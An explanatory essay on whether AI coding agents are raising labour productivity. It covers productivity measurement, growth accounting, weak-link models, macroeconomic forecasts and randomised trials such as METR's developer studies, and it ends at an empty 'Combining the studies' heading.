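# Are AI coding agents raising labour productivity across the economy?

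## What labour productivity measures and how coding agents could raise it

Labour productivity is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services an economy produces per hour worked. Over decades, it largely determines how fast incomes can rise. Many programmers now use coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. They estimated that AI tools together raised the number of code changes each developer recorded by 180%, but the number of finished program versions by only 30%.

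Economists disagree about whether AI's effects have reached the national productivity figures. In an op-ed reported by Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put US productivity growth in 2025 at roughly 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged the effect on national productivity small so far and thought the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI. Part of the difficulty is that the national figure covers much more than technology, and code is only one part of technology.

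### Output per hour

*Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, defines labour productivity as real output divided by hours worked. For the business sector, output means value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the energy, materials and services they buy from others to produce it. Without this subtraction, a chip inside a laptop would be counted twice. Hours worked means time on the job, including coffee breaks but not paid holidays, and covers the self-employed and unpaid family workers as well as employees.

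The business-sector figure leaves out government, households and nonprofit institutions. Statisticians estimate output there mainly from what the workers earn, so measured output rises and falls with measured input, and measured productivity barely changes even if workers get more done. A tax office that halves the time it needs to update its software therefore adds nothing directly to the business-sector figure.

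A hypothetical software firm has ten programmers who work a total of 20,000 hours a year. It starts paying $200,000 a year for a coding agent, and prices stay the same. The agent speeds up the programmers' work, but the effect on the firm's productivity depends on how the saved time is used.

| | Before the agent | Sells more software | Sells the same, works fewer hours | Writes more code, sells the same |
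|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $3.0m | $3.5m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Purchases from other firms | $0.6m | $0.8m | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Value added | $2.4m | $2.7m | $2.2m | $2.2m |
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Value added per hour | $120 | $135 | $137.50 | $110 |

In the right-hand column the programmers may have doubled their code, and the firm's labour productivity has still fallen by 8%. Code that brings in no extra sales is not extra output, and the agent costs money. (The $200,000 is revenue for the agent's supplier, so if the supplier is in the same country the national total does not lose it.)

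### What growth in output per hour consists of

A rise in output per hour does not identify its own cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions in a technical note that the measure reflects "the joint effects of many influences", technology and capital investment among them. To separate the influences, economists use growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow introduced in 1957. In words:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital deepening + contribution of changes in workforce skills + growth in total factor productivity

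In symbols:

g(Y/H) = a × g(K/H) + (1 − a) × g(S) + g(A)

Here g means a yearly growth rate, Y is output, H is hours, K is capital, S is an index of the workforce's skill and experience, and A is total factor productivity (TFP). The weight a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital; workers receive the rest. Using these shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive enough for each input to earn the value of what it adds, and that doubling every input doubles output.

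Capital deepening is a rise in the equipment, buildings and software available per hour worked. If capital receives 40% of income and capital per hour grows by 3%, deepening adds 1.2 percentage points to growth in output per hour. To calculate the skills term, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers in each detailed industry into 192 groups by age, sex, education and whether they work for themselves, and weights each group's hours by its pay. This term can rise when a firm stops hiring beginners, even if no one gets better at the job.

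TFP is the remainder, so it includes the effects of new technology, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses, as well as any error in measuring the other terms.

Output per hour in the US business sector grew by 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, according to *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a San Francisco Fed commentary. Capital investment and more intensive use of existing resources accounted for 1.3 percentage points of that and TFP for 0.7, which leaves about half a point for workforce skills. Crediting all 2.5% to better technology would overstate its measured contribution more than threefold.

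The "more intensive use" in Li's figures is utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. A restaurant with the same cooks and stoves serves more dinners on a full night than on a quiet one. In the basic identity, the extra dinners look like a gain in TFP, though the kitchen hasn't improved. Economists therefore estimate changes in utilisation and remove them. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a quarterly data series, TFP rose by 1.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but fell by 0.42% after the adjustment. This is weak evidence that technology got worse, because it covers only four quarters and the quarterly method omits corrections, such as one for imperfect competition, that the full method includes. It does suggest that the year's rise in TFP came from busier workers and machines rather than better methods.

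Recessions and recoveries also distort plain output per hour. *Productivity During and Since the Pandemic* (Fernald, Li and colleagues, 2024) described a surge in US labour productivity in 2020 that had almost entirely reversed by mid-2024. This fits an older pattern in which productivity rises temporarily during recessions.

### Coding tools and the path of a software change

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into three generations. The first, autocomplete, suggests the next lines as the programmer types. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in June 2022, was the first such tool based on a language model to become widely used. The second generation, which arrived in early 2025, consists of agents that work under the programmer's supervision. The programmer describes a task, and the agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes while the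 programmer watches and approves. Agents in the third generation complete a whole task, such as fixing a fault, on a remote computer without supervision and return a finished proposal. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised agents has become less clear.

In the code editor Cursor, autocomplete users outnumbered agent users by 2.5 to 1 in March 2025. About a year later, agent users outnumbered autocomplete users by 2 to 1 (InfoQ, 2026), and agents working alone wrote 35% of the code changes that Cursor's own engineers accepted. Measurements from 2023 or 2024 therefore mostly concern autocomplete, which has since become the smaller part of AI-assisted programming.

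Writing code is also only the first step in changing software. Suppose a payroll program has to handle a new tax rule. The programmer writes the code and records related edits as a commit, a labelled bundle that the team can later undo. When the work is complete, the programmer opens a pull request, asking colleagues to review the proposed changes. They may ask for corrections before merging the changes into the main version of the program. Later the company packages this change with others into a release, a numbered version that customers can install. The change cannot raise output per hour outside the software company until payroll clerks start using it.

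The tools cover different parts of the process from writing code to releasing it. In Demirer and colleagues' mapping, autocomplete speeds up only the writing of code. An agent working alongside the programmer writes code across many files and also helps with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising the changes. An agent working alone can produce the commits and the pull request itself. People still review the proposed changes before they are added to the program, and the mapping gives AI no part in preparing the release.

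### From a faster programmer to the national figure

Coding agents could raise labour productivity most directly by reducing the hours needed to produce the same software. If the payroll company needs 16,000 hours instead of 20,000, its output per hour rises. National output per hour rises too, by an amount that depends on what the programmers do with the other 4,000 hours. If they move to equally valuable work, their new output adds to the national total. If they find no work, national output per hour still rises because their hours are no longer counted, but the country produces no more than before.

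Cheaper software is another route. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, explains in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that higher productivity lowers costs and therefore prices, so customers buy more. To show this, statistics must separate prices from quantities. If a firm sells twice as many licences at half the price, its revenue is unchanged, and the statistics show its real output doubling only if the official price index captures the fall in price.

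Cheaper or better software then spreads into other industries, where most of the economy's hours are worked. A hospital might use it to schedule operating theatres, or a haulage firm to plan its routes. Because the accounts treat software as capital, part of the resulting gain in output per hour will appear as capital deepening in the industry that uses the software, and TFP may hardly change. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) interprets the recent US figures in roughly this way, as a sign that workers have better tools but that efficiency has not, so far, improved more broadly. AI could therefore be raising output per hour even when TFP growth is weak.

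Research is the slowest route by which coding agents could raise productivity, but it may be the largest. Scientists and engineers depend on software to run simulations and analyse data, and Carollo and colleagues say that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, including research on AI itself. How much this can raise economic growth is contested. In some of the growth models that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys, the work that is hardest to improve limits growth even after machines take over much of the search for ideas. In another, growth can keep accelerating if automation advances fast enough.

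### A rise, its cause and its duration

Whether coding agents are raising productivity depends on several questions, each with different evidence. One is whether productivity growth has picked up at all. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone. This means that output per hour grew by about 0.9% in those three months and would grow by 3.6% if it kept that pace for a year. Quarterly growth varies too much for a single quarter to show a trend.

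If productivity growth has picked up, AI may not be the cause. In the Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy, and concludes that the timing is some evidence against AI being the only initial cause. AI could still have contributed later, alongside other causes.

Even if AI caused a rise in labour productivity, the rise may not have come from coding agents. The FRED Blog's *Artificial intelligence and aggregate productivity*, from the St. Louis Fed, notes that building data centres adds to the capital stock and so can raise labour productivity, though the effect on TFP is uncertain. This can happen whether or not programmers use agents. Tools that arrived in 2025 also cannot explain growth in 2023 and 2024.

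Coding agents could raise productivity growth temporarily, which is a level effect, or lastingly, which is a growth effect. Suppose output per hour would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year, its average in the 2010s. With a level effect, agents might raise output per hour by 3% over three years, so growth would run at 2.5% for those years and then return to 1.5%. With a growth effect, growth might rise to 2.2% a year, the pace Syverson finds since mid-2022, and stay there. The table shows how far output per hour would stand above the old path in each case.

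| Years since the start | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 14.7% |

The level effect produces the better growth figures for the first three years, and the growth effect needs more than four years to overtake it, so a short run of good data cannot show which effect is occurring. How the gain arises offers some guidance. A firm can save the same programming hours only once, whereas a faster flow of new ideas would raise the growth rate as well as the level. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) drew this distinction before any of the current agents existed. However, if each generation of tools brings its own one-time gain soon after the last, the gains together look like a growth effect for as long as the tools keep improving.

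## How large an effect economic theory predicts

Economists have a standard way to estimate the one-time gain from a new technology, based on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. The method requires only two numbers: the share of the economy's costs that the technology affects, and the fraction of those costs that it saves.

Suppose a country spends 2% of its income on some activity and learns to do the same work for 30% less. It frees people and machines worth 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% of its income, and they can produce something else. Total output rises by about 0.6%. In general:

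rise in economy-wide TFP ≈ activity's share of costs × percentage cost saving

Like growth accounting, the rule assumes competitive markets. It also assumes that people whose labour is freed find equally valuable work. It is an approximation for changes that are small relative to the whole economy, such as halving the cost of a minor activity, and becomes less reliable as the saving grows.

### Coding's share of the economy

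Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that software makes up about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces. They base this on the publishing industry, which includes software publishers and made up just under 1.7% of GDP in 2021. This share is a rough measure of the cost of programming, because it includes salespeople and managers at software companies but leaves out programmers who work for banks, hospitals and retailers. All the gains below are proportional to the share, so they would halve if programming cost only 1% of GDP.

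| Cost saving on software work | Total rise in TFP | Per year, over three years | Output per hour, per year, with added investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.07 points | 0.10 points |
| 30% | 0.6% | 0.20 points | 0.31 points |
| 60% | 1.2% | 0.40 points | 0.62 points |

The last column allows for capital deepening. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, and firms buy more equipment until capital has grown in line with output. Output per hour then rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, which averaged 65% in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Firms need years to make those investments, so the column is an upper limit for a three-year period.

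US productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s. A 60% saving with all the investment arriving at once would almost match that increase, but only for three years. A 30% saving would produce less than half of it.

A 60% saving on software work is also much harder to achieve than a 60% saving on writing code. Programmers spend about 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs, according to estimates by Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in the company's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025). If agents cut the time for both activities by 60% and left the rest of the job unchanged, the whole job would take 23% less time. The national gain would be just under 0.5%, before subtracting what the agents cost.

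### Weak links in making software

Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with teammates. AI does not speed up these stages, which economists call weak links, so they limit the total.

How tightly a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, inputs work only in fixed proportions, and extra code without extra review is useless. At σ = 1 or above, a large enough amount of one input can compensate for a shortage of the other. The standard formula that covers all these cases is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. For software, with code as one input and human review and coordination as the other, it becomes:

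output multiple = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w) × B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the factor by which code increases, B is the factor by which review increases, and w is the weight of code. A weight of 0.5 means that the first 1% increase in code raises output by 0.5%.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 from the way gains shrink between written code and finished releases. That makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose code output rises to 2.8 times its old level, matching the 180% increase in commits that they found, while review stays the same and the weights are equal:

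- 2.8^(−3) = 0.046
- 0.5 × 0.046 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.523
- 0.523^(−1/3) = 1.24

Final output rises by about 24% when code output nearly triples. If code became unlimited, the first term would shrink to zero and final output would rise by 26% (0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26), so nearly tripling code output achieves nearly all the gain that code alone can bring.

The 24% is close to the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured, but this is not independent confirmation, because the elasticity comes from the same data. The equal weights are also an assumption. Other values change the result considerably:

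| Elasticity | Weight of code | Code × 2.8 | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 52% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 47% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% | no limit |

Faster review changes the predicted effect even more. With the elasticity still at 0.25, equal weights and code at 2.8 times its old level, final output rises by 24% if review capacity stays the same, by 80% if agents also raise it by half, and by 127% if they double it. Once code is this plentiful, raising review capacity by half increases output more than unlimited additional code would.

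Real software passes through several stages before release, and each one reduces the gain. Adding a second stage with the same weights and elasticity as the first cuts the 24% gain to about 10%. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a modest tool near the end of the process can raise final output more than a powerful one at the beginning. Code written with autocomplete goes through five more stages before release, while a whole pull request produced by an agent goes through two.

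Their calculation probably understates the long-run gain in one respect, because it holds human effort at the later stages fixed. They acknowledge that programmers would in practice reallocate their time. Someone who no longer types code could use that time to review it.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to national output. They ask what would happen if AI made software production infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If s is software's share of GDP, output would grow by a factor of:

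(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If AI made the supply of code unlimited, the gain in economic output would depend on software's share of GDP and on how easily software can replace other inputs, measured by the elasticity of substitution (σ). Software is only 2% of GDP, so output would rise by 0.7% if σ is 0.25, 2% if σ is 0.5 and 6% if σ is 0.75. If software's share were 50%, output would rise by 26% with σ at 0.25.

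Infinitely productive software would add 0.7% to output in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, less than the 1.2% from a 60% cost saving under Hulten's rule, because the two treat freed resources differently. Hulten's rule includes the value of the people and machines that the saving releases for other work. Jones and Tonetti hold the rest of the economy's inputs fixed, so the people who used to make software produce nothing new. If all the people and machines used to make software moved to equally productive work elsewhere, output would rise by about another 2%. The combined gain would be 2.7% when σ is 0.25 and 4.1% when it is 0.5, or 0.3 to 0.4 points a year over ten years from perfect automation of software alone.

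These results depend on σ being well below one. Jones and Tonetti base their value for σ partly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of many such studies put the average elasticity at 0.3, and two more recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Firms can also respond to costs by automating new tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper bound on σ and use 0.3.

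They also point out that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computing equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. This is good evidence about earlier machines, but it is less certain to apply to agents, which can take on some of the planning and checking that people had to do themselves with earlier software.

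### Forecasts built by adding up tasks

The same arithmetic can cover every job that AI affects. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. According to the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, the result is only about 0.06% of extra TFP growth a year, or roughly 0.6% over a decade. A 14% cost saving on 4.5% of the economy's work would produce about the same ten-year total.

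Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices in 2024 and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his estimate. That adds up to about 7% over a decade, which would require something like a 35% saving on a fifth of all work.

Anthropic based its estimate on 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI, and the average time saving was 80%. Anthropic then weighted each task by the time workers in an occupation spend on it and by that occupation's share of all US wages. It assumed that AI had no effect on tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

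The total was 1.8 percentage points a year of extra labour productivity growth over ten years, or about 1.1 points a year of growth in total factor productivity. Software developers accounted for 19% of the labour productivity gain, or about 0.34 points a year.

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and a separate sample from businesses that build Claude into their own software. It then reduced the time savings to allow for tasks Claude fails at. A further version added weak links within each occupation, with an elasticity of 0.5. The table converts Anthropic's labour productivity figures to TFP, using the 64% labour share from its first estimate.

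| Forecast | Extra TFP growth per year | Total over ten years, before compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 points | 0.6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points | 7% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.1 points | 11% |
| Anthropic, January 2026, allowing for failures | 0.6 to 0.8 points | 6% to 8% |
| Anthropic, January 2026, allowing for failures and weak links | 0.4 to 0.5 points | 4% to 5% |

With both corrections, Anthropic's figure falls below Aghion and Bunel's but remains at least six times Acemoglu's.

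The estimate depends heavily on how many tasks count as affected. In its January report, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, and estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points. Anthropic chose the cutoff of 200 because it reproduced the company's earlier estimate of 1.8 points, so the January figure is not independent support for that estimate. A few conversations about a task are also weak evidence that most people who do that work could use AI for it.

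The saving per task is just as uncertain. Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of task length against records for 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than the developers' own forecasts, but this check didn't measure how much time people save. The estimates of time saved leave out any time users spend checking or correcting the work after the conversation ends, and Anthropic acknowledges that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings.

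Estimates also depend on how a large time saving is converted into a productivity gain. Acemoglu's formula uses the percentage saved. Anthropic uses the logarithm of the speed-up, so a task that takes one-fifth of the time counts as a gain of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, instead of 0.80. The two methods give almost the same answer for small savings, but the logarithm doubles the result when the saving is 80%. The logarithm is right if σ equals one, when people do much more of a task because it takes less time. If they need only a fixed amount of the task, the percentage is more accurate.

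Adoption affects both the size and the timing of the gain. All three forecasts cover roughly a decade, and Anthropic assumes that the whole economy will be using Claude or similar systems by the end of it. If that took only five years, the yearly gain would double but last half as long. If only half the economy had adopted the tools after ten years, the extra growth would be about half as large. New technologies often spread slowly, so universal use within a decade is a generous assumption.

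Anthropic's other main assumption, which works in the opposite direction, is that AI's abilities will stay at their late-2025 level for ten years. They have already improved since then.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Adding up savings task by task counts only work that people already do. If a small clinic could never afford its own scheduling program and an agent now writes one for $50, the sum omits the benefit because the clinic had no programming bill to reduce. Acemoglu explicitly applies Hulten's theorem on the condition that AI works through cost savings and productivity improvements on individual tasks. Anthropic says its own estimate cannot predict how firms will reorganise production around AI, although reorganising production brought the largest gains from electricity and computing.

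Every industry uses software, but that is only partly a reason to think that 2% of GDP understates its importance. Hulten's rule already counts savings on the software that hospitals and haulage firms buy, because their payments are part of the software industry's revenue. However, a fixed 2% leaves out new uses. When software becomes cheaper, firms use it for work that people now do by hand, so a larger share of the economy benefits from better software.

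Improvements in machines seem to have raised output in the past mainly because firms kept finding more tasks for them. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had kept automating only the tasks that machines already did in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their TFP growth between then and 2023. The 87% figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly firms had automated tasks. If the true rate was half as high, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and their method no longer shows that automation drove most of the growth.

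Agents are also moving beyond code. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI did the work that earns half of that share, roughly the work that people could do remotely on a computer. If AI were infinitely productive at all these tasks, GDP would rise by just under a fifth when σ is 0.3 and by half when it is 0.5. These gains are finite but much larger than software alone could bring.

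The strongest reason to expect a larger effect is that faster research raises growth, which a calculation of one-time savings leaves out. If some of the ideas from that research make further automation possible, each round of progress speeds up the next.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones accepts that such an acceleration is possible but expects it to take a long time, because research has weak links too. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. On this view, growth speeds up substantially only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold output back. Jones expects this delay even while assuming that AI will keep improving very quickly (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

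In this framework, even a small share of tasks left to people can limit output. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, and people still did the other 5%, such as teaching kindergarten or calming a patient with dementia. With σ at 0.3, output would rise to about 3.6 times its old level. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5%.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate increasing automation, including the automation of research. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. Income can't become infinite in a real economy, but the date shows how long even very fast automation takes to overcome the weak links. Jones and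 Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary.

In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), considers even this too slow and expects at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

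The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how fast AI takes over the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950, and that the computer industry automated 4.2% a year between 1987 and 2017. Automating half of the remaining tasks would take about 41 years at the slower rate and about 16 at the faster one.

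## What controlled experiments on programmers found

Estimating how much coding tools add to national output requires knowing how much time they save on a task. Usage records alone cannot show this, because programmers who use AI differ from those who don't. Suppose a company's AI users finish 12 tasks a month and its other programmers finish 8. If the AI users were already finishing 11 before they had the tool, it added one task a month rather than four.

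In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the tool and who doesn't. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and all other traits, measured or not. Any later difference comes from the tool or from chance, and the margin of error shows how much chance could explain.

Without such a comparison, researchers have to guess what would have happened without AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked language models to estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. It treats the resulting estimate of time saved as an upper limit, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

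### The autocomplete trials

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot just before its general release in June 2022. They hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed. They randomly assigned 45 programmers to receive Copilot, while the other 50 could search the internet but not use Copilot. Timing stopped when a program passed twelve automatic tests.

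Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. That interval is equivalent to working between about 1.3 and 9 times as fast, so the trial is good evidence that Copilot helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

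The task, writing a basic web server, also favoured the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) points out that such a server is unlike most software work and probably resembles many programs in the model's training data.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) instead studied ordinary work, combining trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random group of developers before the rest. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the trials, and the researchers analysed the data.

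Developers with access to AI completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Results from the individual companies were even less precise. The experiments measured completed tasks by counting pull requests. Becker and colleagues object that a programmer can split the same work into more pull requests without getting more done.

Taken at face value, 26% more tasks per developer means about 21% less time per task. If that saving applied to all the work of making software, and software cost 2% of GDP, Hulten's rule would give a one-time national gain of about 0.4%, or anywhere from 0.1% to 0.6% given the margin of error. (Peng and colleagues reach a similar 2% from wages: Americans in computer and mathematical jobs earned $464.8 billion in 2021.)

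### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers for a trial using the AI tools of February to June 2025. The programmers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

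Each programmer listed real faults to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

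The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. That figure is adjusted for difficulty because the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34%.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they thought they had needed 48 minutes with it, but they had needed 71. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

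People sometimes underestimate how much these tools help. Participants in Peng and colleagues' trial put the gain at 35%, well below the measured 56%, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Knowing about METR's earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or too cautious.

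Screen recordings suggest why AI slowed the programmers down. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Inexperience with the tools is a less likely explanation, because people who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount.

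Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings and say it is compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also had only 16 programmers, so the margin of error is wide. It does show that capable people can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time, even after weeks of using it.

### When programmers will not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

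| Trial | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest that AI saves time, but neither rules out no effect. METR considers both unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

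A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 60% on the other three, and all ten take equally long by hand. The average saving is 25%, but if programmers withhold those three tasks, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of only 10%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that enter the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the programmers' work.

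Unfinished tasks can also hide some of AI's benefit. Some programmers were less likely to complete a task when they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when AI is forbidden, the tasks they finish without it will be easier on average, and the comparison will understate how much AI helps. Agents also make time harder to record, because programmers often work on something else while an agent runs. Counting all of that waiting time as work on the agent's task would understate the time saved.

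The choice of tasks can also exaggerate the gain. Some participants told METR that agents had led them to take on more work that suits AI. A trial made up of such tasks would overstate the time agents save on the work these programmers used to do. Researchers who set the tasks themselves run the same risk if they choose short, self-contained problems that are easy to mark.

METR thinks the late-2025 figures probably understate the time saved, and that by early 2026 AI was speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. Part of its evidence is participants' own reports, which its first trial gave good reason to distrust. Participants' refusal to work without AI is stronger evidence that they value the tools, but they may value them for making work easier rather than faster. Some programmers in the first trial said that working with AI took less effort, even though it slowed them down.

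The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. Higher pay would bring back some of the people who refuse, at greater expense. Banning AI for all of a programmer's tasks would prevent them from choosing between tasks, but would drive more people away. Giving everyone the same task would also solve the problem of withheld tasks, but the work would be less like their normal job.

### Trials of newer agents

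These trials tested tools that are now old. In 2022, Copilot ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares only its name with OpenAI's current coding agent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the earlier productivity studies as tests of autocomplete or chat tools. That is slightly too broad, because Cursor already included an agent during METR's first trial, though the agent ran on models from early 2025.

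METR tracks progress by the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed about twelve. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. By November, the abilities of new models had become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Test tasks are tidier than ordinary work, so a twelvefold increase in task length does not mean that productivity rose by the same factor. Still, the 19% slowdown should not be used as an estimate for today's agents.

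METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, avoids the problem of refusal by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

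If the result holds up, replacing one 2026 model with another nearly doubled the speed of skilled people on a demanding task. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much faster either model made people than they would have been unaided. The task also had a single number to improve, so an agent got clear feedback on every attempt. Much commercial programming has no such number, and a programmer may first have to find out what the customer wants.

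### Combining the studies

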